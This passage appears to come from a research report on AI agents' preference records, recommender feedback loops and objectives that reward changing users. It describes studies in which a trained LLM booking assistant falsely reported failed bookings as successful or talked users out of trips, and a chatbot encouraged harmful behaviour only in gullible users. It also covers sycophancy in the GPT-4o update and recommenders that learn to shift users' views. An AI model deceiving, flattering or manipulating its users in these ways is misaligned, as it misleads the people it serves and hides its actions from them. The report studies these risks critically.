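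Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The software checks the ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, this raised the share of pairs in which the agent got both right from 21% to 51% for one model and from 17% to 36% for another. Unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% for the first model and from 30% to 9% for the second. In real chatbot conversations, however, users accepted 41.3% of proposals only implicitly, so a ledger that requires an explicit yes would miss many agreements.

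### Preferences formed while answering

So far, we have assumed that the user has a preference θ before anyone asks about it. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering. The best-known evidence comes from gambles, including an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

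These reversals probably occur because a question about price draws attention to the sums of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Similarly, a booking agent that asks "What is the most you would pay?" may learn something different than if it showed the user two rooms and asked which they prefer. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people build preferences on the spot from the cues at hand, even misleading ones. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who books hotels every month may therefore give steadier answers than someone planning a first cruise.

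When the agent asks also matters. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated features of jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, before and after choosing between two imaginary offers. At the point of decision, they liked the features of their chosen offer more, and those of the other offer less, than they had at first. A week later, the ratings were back near their starting level. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. If a user says halfway through a booking that location matters most, the agent can rely on that for this booking, but should ask again another day before making it a general rule.

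Other constructed preferences may last longer. Wu cites experiments in which researchers swapped people's choice of a face or a political opinion for a different one. People who didn't notice the swap later made choices, or intended to vote, in line with the swapped answer. An agent that tells a user "you prefer upmarket hotels" might therefore help create the preference it reports.

### Wording, visible entries and expiry dates

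When the agent asks about a preference, it should describe the options neutrally and say which trips the answer covers, as in "For this weekend, should I look under $100, around $280, or both?" The question "Shall I keep finding you nicer hotels?" is worse because it suggests the answer, calls the expensive rooms nicer, and doesn't specify whether it is about this trip or every trip. The agent should also vary the order of the options, because position can affect the choice. In an experiment Wu recounts, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost almost four to one over the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. Finally, the agent should leave every option unselected, because a user who clicks past a preselected answer may not have read it.

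None of this makes a question fully neutral. In the casino, two reasonable questions produced opposite rankings. It is probably safest for the agent to ask in the form in which it will use the answer. If it will be choosing between rooms, it can show the user two real rooms with their prices. Storing the question with the answer also lets the agent judge later how much the wording may have influenced the answer.

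A visible list of entries lets users find errors that never show up in the results, such as a filter that hides good hotels. *What should AI forget?* (2026) summarises research showing that users often have an incomplete idea of what an AI system remembers. In one study it covers, displaying the memory improved people's opinion of a chatbot, while memory without a display lowered it, though a better opinion doesn't mean the record is more accurate. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what users said from what the system inferred, and letting them edit entries and mark events as completed. Marking the wedding as completed would stop those bookings from affecting later searches. The study did not test these recommendations.

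Deleting an entry may not remove all of its effects. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed individual exchanges from a memory held in a language model's internal state. The model then revealed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was told to forget them, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Notes have a similar problem when the agent has inferred other entries from the deleted one, so a deletion should trigger the same rollback as a bad source.

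Expiry dates help with entries that users never think to check. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, thought a week was long enough to remember a temporary mood. The fading ratings in Simon and colleagues' experiments also support early expiry dates for answers users give while making a decision, though neither study tested expiry dates.

When an entry for a longer-lasting preference has an old date, the agent can ask the user about it instead of deleting it. If a preference has a 2% chance of changing each month, an entry left unconfirmed for a year has about a 22% chance of being out of date. At the costs assumed above, checking it would save about $0.65 before a shortlist and $13 before a non-refundable booking, so a question that costs $1 is worth asking only before the booking.

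## Feedback loops in recommender systems and in browser agents

An agent can't ask the user about everything, so it also learns from what the user picks, usually from options the agent itself has selected. Recommender systems, which select the films, products or posts a person sees, have long learned this way, and researchers have studied the resulting feedback loop in simulations and on real platforms.

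The loop has three steps. The system uses its record of the user to select and order options, and the user chooses one. The system treats the choice as evidence about the user and updates the record, which shapes the next selection. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same loop in agents and predicts that repetition will bring an agent progressively closer to its user. That works if the choices contain new information about the user. If they mostly reflect the system's earlier selections, the system's confidence in its record increases without the record becoming more accurate.

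The loop can cause record error, where the system's record of the user's preferences becomes wrong though the user hasn't changed, or an induced preference shift, where the preferences themselves change. In both cases, the log shows the user picking more and more of what the system offers. Better evidence can correct the record but can't reverse a change in the user.

### A preference that does not exist

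Suppose a user often visits the same city and is indifferent between two hotels, A and B. About 70% of the time, the user books whichever hotel is listed first, because it looks fine and there is no reason to read on. The agent counts the bookings and lists the hotel with more first.

On the first visit, the agent has no preference and happens to list A first. The user probably books A, so the agent lists A first again. As long as A stays ahead, the user books it 70% of the time, and the record approaches 70 to 30.

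The lead can switch between the hotels early on. When A is one booking ahead, B has a 3/7 (43%) chance of ever drawing level. When A is five ahead, that chance is (3/7)^5, or about 1.4%. Luck determines which hotel eventually takes a permanent lead.

An agent that ignored list order would conclude from the logit model (with β = 1) that the user values A about 0.85 units above B, when the true difference is zero. Logging the order isn't enough if A was always first, because the log would fit an indifferent user who favours the top of the list and a user who likes A and ignores the order equally well.

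Randomising the order distinguishes these users. A now comes first half the time, so the indifferent user books it 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% of the time, while the user who likes A still books it 70% of the time.

The agent doesn't have to show both orders equally often. Suppose it lists B first on 10 of 100 visits, chosen at random, and A first on the other 90. It can then count each of those 10 visits nine times, so that both orders carry equal weight.

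| Order | Visits | Bookings of A and B | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 90 | 63 and 27 | 63 and 27 |
| B first | 10 | 3 and 7 | 27 and 63 |
| Total | 100 | 66 and 34 | 90 and 90 |

The correction depends entirely on ten bookings, so in practice it would be noisy. If B had never come first, no weighting could recover the answer.

The 70% is invented, and the effect of position on a real booking site may be smaller. Ursu used data from an experiment that varied Expedia's rankings and estimated the average position effect at $1.92, which is lower than earlier estimates made without such an experiment. The earlier estimates may have counted some of the appeal that earned hotels a high rank as an effect of position. An agent can therefore also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real preference to the order of the list.

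### Retraining on the system's own results

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this kind of record error in a community of 100 users. "Algorithmic confounding" means that a system learns from behaviour its own recommendations have influenced, without accounting for that influence.

Their model holds tastes fixed. Each item has a constant value to each user, who can judge most of that value (98% on average) before choosing. In every round, each user picks the item with the highest

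perceived value × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's rank in the list. The second item must therefore seem 1.7 times as good as the first to beat it, and the tenth must seem 6.3 times as good. Ten new items arrive each round, and nobody picks the same item twice.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew every item's true value to every user. They measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen.

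When the systems' only training came after 50 rounds, similar users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. When the systems retrained every round, all four made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the effect kept growing with no matching gain in the value users received. Users who lost the most value also tended to have grown most like their nearest neighbour. Users' tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour had changed.

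The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the systems that retrained began after only 10 rounds of random recommendations and so also had less unbiased data to start from. Still, the effect grew with each round, as it would in a feedback loop. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting the data to correct for the influence of the recommendations increased the value to users and made their behaviour less alike.

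### When exposure changes the user

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests can change. It uses "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of content and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, to study the two separately.

Let μ_t(a) be the user's interest in item a. In the simulation, a user who sees the item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ_t(a))). A click adds a fixed amount δ(a) to the interest, and seeing the item without clicking subtracts δ(a). If δ(a) is positive, each click makes the next one more likely. An interest "degenerates" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

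Jiang and colleagues prove two results about an item that the system keeps showing forever:

- The interest degenerates if there is some level above which it always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. It may still come back from time to time.
- If each step is also limited in size, and very high interests tend to rise while very low ones tend to fall, the interest goes to one extreme and stays there.

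Under these conditions, the system can affect only how fast the interest degenerates, unless it stops showing the item.

In each of the simulation's 5,000 rounds, the system showed the user five of 100 items. Interests degenerated fastest under a system that always chose the items with the largest δ. They degenerated more slowly under a system that knew the user's current interests exactly, more slowly still under two systems that learned from clicks, and slowest under random recommendations. Under every system except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

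A perfect preference record is therefore no protection against changing the user. The system that knew the user's interests exactly had no record error at all, yet it changed those interests faster than the systems that had to learn them. It also had no goal of changing anyone. (Some training objectives do reward changing the user, but the loop doesn't depend on that.)

The best remedies in the simulation were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no item was recommended endlessly. But when Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the perfectly informed system, degeneration sped up, because the noise helped the system find the items that reinforced themselves fastest.

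These results depend on how people respond to repetition, as a simpler version of the model in the paper's appendix makes clear:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)·μ_t + b

If k is positive, an interest moves further from its resting level with each exposure. If k is between −2 and 0, it returns to that level. An interest that starts one unit above its resting level is 6.7 units above it after 20 exposures if k = 0.1, but only 0.12 units above it if k = −0.1. Both cases are plausible, since a person may get hooked on a series and tire of a song, but we can't tell from the mathematics which is more common.

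Shuffling the list doesn't settle this either. If a year of stays has made the user fond of hotel A, their choices from a shuffled list will correctly show that fondness, but we still won't know whether it would have developed without the agent.

### Evidence from YouTube and X

Most field studies of whether recommenders change people concern political content. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' preferences. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the videos the person had watched, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one.

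On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real user had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. This is evidence that YouTube's recommender was not drawing these users towards the extremes, at least in early 2023, after the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

The study measured what the recommender supplied, but it could not measure changes in opinion because it used bots. It also treated people's actual viewing as their own preference, though these people already used YouTube and earlier recommendations may have helped shape what they watched.

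A second experiment measured how quickly the recommender caught up when a user changed or, in this report's terms, how long a record error lasted. Bots watched far-right content and then switched to videos from a moderate user's history. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, however long the far-right history was. The homepage took longer, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a little far-right content after 90 moderate videos.

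*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States on a site that resembled YouTube. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the four were evenly split.

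The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Random choices would have shifted the share by about 12 points. Opinions hardly changed, with most effects on a policy scale from 0 to 1 indistinguishable from zero and the two exceptions at 0.03 and 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinion than those that didn't.

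This looks a lot like the hotel example. A system that learned from the participants' choices would have recorded more partisan tastes, even though surveys showed almost no change in their views.

In a longer experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did move users' views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but it didn't change party identification or hostility between the parties. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

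Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow these activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. In the group that started without the algorithm, 11.7% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. This mechanism could explain why earlier studies that only switched an algorithm off found no political effect. However, users had picked their original feed themselves, so those who started with the algorithm and those who started without it may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

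The results from YouTube and X are compatible. Participants in the first three experiments by Liu and colleagues watched an average of 23 minutes of video, which may be too little to change opinions, even if seven weeks of using a feed on X can shift them slightly. The platforms and their content also differ.

The first three experiments were short and could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale, so they could have missed small changes that build up over many sessions. If each session moved opinions by 0.002 and the changes added up, 100 sessions would move them by 0.2. The changes might equally fade between sessions, as the shifts in job ratings measured by Simon and colleagues did. Averages can also miss large changes in a few people. If 2% of people moved by 0.5 and everyone else stayed put, the average change would be 0.01, too small to detect. Most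 participants had presumably used recommenders for years, so these experiments compare one kind of exposure with another and can't show what people would want if they had never had any.

It is hard to say whether tastes in hotels are easier to change than political opinions. Many people have firm political views but few firm views about hotels. On the other hand, hotel guests find out what the room is like, so they can correct a mistaken taste.

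### What carries over to a browser agent

A browser agent that keeps notes on one person doesn't pool data across users, which removes one cause of the increased similarity between users that Chaney and colleagues found, but not the whole effect. Of their four ordinary recommenders, the one most like such an agent matches items to a profile of each user. It increased the similarity between randomly paired users the least, but still more than ideal recommendations would have. Many agents also share an underlying model, whose biases could push their users in the same direction.

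One user also produces little data. Someone who books six hotels a year would take five years to make the 30 choices that YouTube's sidebar needed. Shuffling is also slow, because even over 20 shuffled lists, or more than three years of bookings, an indifferent user would favour one hotel by at least 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. Shuffling is more practical for weekly groceries, but for hotels the agent will learn faster from what the user tells it.

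The feedback loop can also be stronger in an agent than in a feed, because an agent may remove options that a feed would only rank lower. In the ordering example, hotel B still got 30% of the bookings, which showed that the user found it acceptable. If a filter had removed B, the user would have booked A every time, and the agent would have learned nothing about B from those bookings.

Filtering may affect the user's tastes too. *Who Are We Recommending To?* points out that people form some preferences only by seeing the options, such as when they look for a dress that feels right for a friend's wedding. An agent that narrows the list too early could prevent such a preference from forming, even without persuading the user of anything.

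An agent that also makes the purchases can complete the feedback loop without the user. In the earlier example, each cheap booking triples the agent's estimate of the odds that the user puts price first. Starting from even odds, one booking by the user raises them to 3 to 1. If the agent then makes nine cheap bookings and counts them as the user's, the odds reach 59,049 to 1, although it has learned nothing new about the user.

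*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that position effects remained sizeable even when the agent was told to put price first, so its purchases under that instruction are still biased evidence of the user's preferences.

Websites may add another feedback loop. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects shops to base recommendations on the joint history of users and their agents. A booking site that learned from an agent's cheap bookings could show that account more cheap hotels, and the agent might treat the new list as a sign of what is available. Sun also notes that an agent can see the user's history across many sites. That history may include purchases the user made without the agent, which are valuable because the agent had no part in them.

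An error can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as cost-consciousness or impatience, then tested them on tasks where those traits shouldn't matter. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use. But an agent that has noted "prefers cheap hotels" might also choose the cheapest travel insurance, log the purchase, and end up with a record of a user who is frugal about everything.

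Finally, an agent can talk with its user. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that assistants may strengthen the feedback loop because they can write a new argument for each user, infer things from what the user says, and remember them across sessions. They offer this as a hypothesis, which trials of AI assistants can test more directly than studies of feeds can.

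The agent can also break the loop by telling the user what it has left out. For example, it could say that it has hidden 40 hotels above $100 and offer to show them. It can also explore by adding one $280 room to a shortlist of $90 rooms, in a random position, and logging that it did so. Looking at the extra room takes the user a few seconds, whereas booking it to see how they react would cost them an extra $190 a night.

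## Why optimising for satisfaction can reward changing the user

Some training objectives reward an agent for changing its user, although a feedback loop can change the user even without such a reward. Suppose a developer trains a booking agent to earn high satisfaction scores over many trips. The agent can raise its scores by finding rooms that suit the user better, or by changing the user so that the rooms it finds please them more.

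### A model of a user who can change

Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries out actions and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

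- S is the set of states of the outside world. For a booking agent, these include the trip, the page and what it has already booked.
- Θ is the set of states the user's mind can be in. Each θ covers anything that affects how the user rates the agent's actions, so it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the current ones and the agent's action.
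- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward for a step as judged by a user in state θ. There is one such function for every θ.

The action a_t appears in T, so the agent can affect the user's mind as well as the world. Since each θ has its own reward function, somebody also has to decide which θ does the scoring. The simplest choice is to score every step by the user as they are at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

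U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

H is the horizon, the number of steps the objective counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks in effect maximise U_RT, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click. The same would be true of an agent trained on a rating after every booking. (Objectives that use the user's earlier or later preferences have problems of their own.)

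The test for an influence incentive starts from the no-agent baseline, which is the probability of each possible sequence θ_0, θ_1, θ_2 and so on under a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the user if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the user. If even one optimal policy did not, the developer could choose it without losing any reward.

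This broad definition includes changes that are only a side effect of the best policy, and it applies whether the change is good or bad.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

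| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from a second example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.)

Over H steps, always doing nothing gives a total reward of 10H. Always showing the theories gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

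| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the system plans at least three steps ahead, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. (The three-step threshold comes from these scores, but two tables in the appendix imply lower thresholds.) Bob originally wanted the system never to do this, even if he later became a believer.

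Bob is invented, but the first half of his story, in which the system converts him, is realistic. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports this kind of persuasion. The second half, in which he rewards the system for more, is a separate assumption.

Bob's greater happiness at the end shows that the system served him well only if the original Bob and the changed Bob score on the same scale and their scores can be added together. The original Bob could object that he would have given a score of −10,000 if he had known that the changed Bob's scores might outweigh his. The changed Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would go on exaggerating without ever reaching a stable total.

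The answer is harder to defend in another of the paper's examples. This user gives 5 points when left alone and 0 when influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 when left alone and 20 when influenced again. They prefer to be left alone in both states. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced user gives higher scores for everything. A booking agent could do something similar by lowering a user's expectations until they give an ordinary room a 9.

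An example in the appendix uses the same numbers as Bob's but is more sympathetic. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and +100 when energised. Many people would approve of the nudge, or at least hesitate to condemn it. The mathematics can therefore show that an objective rewards changing the user, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

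### Long and short horizons

The scores in Bob's case are extreme, but even a small difference can reward changing the user if the horizon is long. Suppose a user rates $90 rooms at 6 out of 10. The agent books a $280 room instead, and the user, annoyed by the bill, rates it 2. They then get used to better rooms and rate every later $280 room 7. Over H trips, the ratings add up to 6H for cheap rooms and 2 + 7(H − 1), or 7H − 5, for expensive ones. The totals are equal after five trips, and changing the user gives a higher total from the sixth. If the later rating were only 6.1, the total would not be higher until the 42nd trip, which would take seven years for someone who books six hotels a year.

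Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and a user with two possible states, the second of which is permanent. If some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after influencing the user than any policy earns without influencing them, then U_RT creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

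The proof uses the same arithmetic as the hotel example. The agent takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence and loses a fixed amount of reward, C, in doing so. Afterwards it gains at least ε per step, so its advantage after h steps is roughly εh − C, which is positive once h exceeds C/ε. Only finitely many policies leave the user alone, so at some horizon a policy that influences the user outperforms all of them. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he reverts whenever the system does nothing, but the arithmetic gives the same result for him.

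An obvious remedy is to give the agent a short horizon. If it counts only the next booking, it sees only the annoyed user's rating of 2 and keeps booking $90 rooms. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes several steps.

Some influence raises satisfaction immediately but lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, headlines that promise more than the article delivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates an ordinary article 5 and clickbait 6, but after one piece of clickbait the disillusioned reader rates every later article 2. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead chooses the ordinary article, because two ordinary articles total 10, while clickbait and the article after it total 8. Similarly, a browser agent could oversell a hotel room because the user rates the booking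 before the stay.

Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon may make other strategies worthwhile, such as building a habit of watching, that a system optimising only one step ahead would not find. They construct a contrived case in which influencing the user is the best policy at every odd horizon but at no even one. A developer can't choose a safe horizon without knowing what kinds of influence are possible and when each is worthwhile.

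### Incentives that training can uncover

It's also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that were meant to optimise only their present performance. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that a system causes in the data it later receives. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would never act on it, however long it trained, and revealed if it eventually would.

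In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best repeatedly replace the worst fifth. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, though each learner was still trained to maximise only its reward in the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation raised their current reward, so the selection step kept them. Even without selection, a simple learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so it credited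 its current cooperation with the reward produced by cooperating earlier.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top, the type of reader who was shown it became more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With selection among 20 recommenders, predictions improved sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The simulation shows that a different training method can increase drift while the stated objective stays the same. It isn't evidence that news sites change people, because the drift was built into the simulation.

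The researchers tried swapping the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own past influence. Swapping them worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) distinguish influence that increases the system's reward from influence that is only a side effect. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations couldn't affect later preferences.

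Bob's system fails this test. If Bob couldn't change, the system would lose 100 points every time it showed him conspiracy theories, so it wouldn't show them. The short-sighted clickbait system passes, because it would choose clickbait whether or not readers lost trust. It still influences readers, so a developer who checked only for tampering would miss that influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users and gave each user 30 recommendations per run. Each recommended article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

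The recommender learned to exploit this with every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it learned their preferences during roughly the first quarter of the run. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and afterwards got more clicks on left-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If showing ten right-wing articles first were enough to raise that user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% limit (an assumption for illustration), the recommender would get 1 click from those ten and 15 from the remaining 20, or 16 in all.

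The training method provably finds the best policy in a problem this small, so the result follows from the assumptions about the users. Those assumptions draw on studies of polarisation on social media, but they describe users who are much simpler than real people. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a few slanted videos hardly changed anybody's opinions. A real recommender would be less able to shift opinions, and would have to learn how from much noisier data.

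### Language models trained on simulated feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

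One of their four settings was a booking assistant whose booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant lower if it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Only the last tries to change what the user wants. All three rely on the user not seeing what the assistant did, and users of browser agents usually don't see this either.

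In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart and to encourage harmful behaviour only in the first, even when that group was 2% of users. A developer who looked at average conversations would have seen almost nothing wrong.

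The model identified gullible or overly dependent users from background information that the researchers had written to suggest those traits. A browser agent's preference record could provide similar clues. An entry such as "usually goes along with my suggestions" may describe a user accurately, but it also marks them as easy to steer.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the behaviour. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced it, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the habit of flattering or agreeing with users).

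This is strong evidence that such training can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but weak evidence about how often real users do. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback isn't representative, but argue that it's plausible for a small minority of users. The model is also old and small by current standards. They expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, because its root cause is imperfect feedback rather than a flaw in their method.

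### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

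The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases, the model's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

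OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare them with the rest. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later said this was a mistake. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and has since said it would add one and let such concerns block a release.

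The case is limited evidence about incentives to influence users. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report measuring whether anyone's preferences or opinions had changed, and a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up without changing what the user wants. The case does show that a company trained a widely used model partly on user approval, and that the resulting model pleased test users while serving them badly.

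In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Optimising over this longer horizon should reduce flattery that people tire of, just as it reduces clickbait. But by Carroll and colleagues' argument, it could also reward slower kinds of influence that leave people more satisfied.

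### Does an agent that only writes notes have this incentive?

One could object that Muse and Dots have no incentive to change their users, since they appear to keep their preference records as notes. An influence incentive is a property of an objective, and a file of notes has no objective. If nobody is training the agent on this user's satisfaction, changing the user brings it no reward.

The objection is correct about training on the individual user. If an agent's weights are fixed, two years of this user's ratings can't train it to favour upgrades, even if the user gives higher ratings after them. But the model that reads the notes and chooses the hotels was itself trained earlier, and that training affects what it chooses.

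Even if an agent only writes notes, its developer may already have trained it on feedback from other users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model could manipulate a person without training on them. It had learned a general policy of encouraging people who seem easily led, and a description of the user was enough to trigger it. The GPT-4o case shows that at least one company has trained a released model on feedback from users. Together, these are good evidence that such an agent can have a tendency to please before it starts working with its user. The evidence that an agent would go from pleasing users to changing what they want comes mainly from simulations.

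The company also chooses which version of the agent to keep. Suppose it compares two versions by retention, the share of users who stay. The first retains 80% of users. The second is identical except that it changes the tastes of 2% of users, making them fonder of what it offers, and 95% of those users stay. Overall retention rises to 80.3%. With 10,000 users in each group, the company couldn't reliably detect that difference, because chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.6 points. With a million in each group, chance would typically move it by only about 0.06 points, so the second version's higher retention would be clear. If the company keeps that version, it has selected for influence over users' tastes without intending to or knowing it.

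Here a product team carries out the selection step from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that looks short-sighted can still end up optimising for the long term. Suppose a recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted value on some long-term measure, such as how long the whole visit will last. The company deploys it, retrains the predictor on the new data and repeats. Each round improves the policy a little, given how the system will behave later in the visit. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends at the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole period the measure covers. An agent retrained on whether users renew their subscription could in this way come to optimise for outcomes months away, though it never plans beyond the next action.

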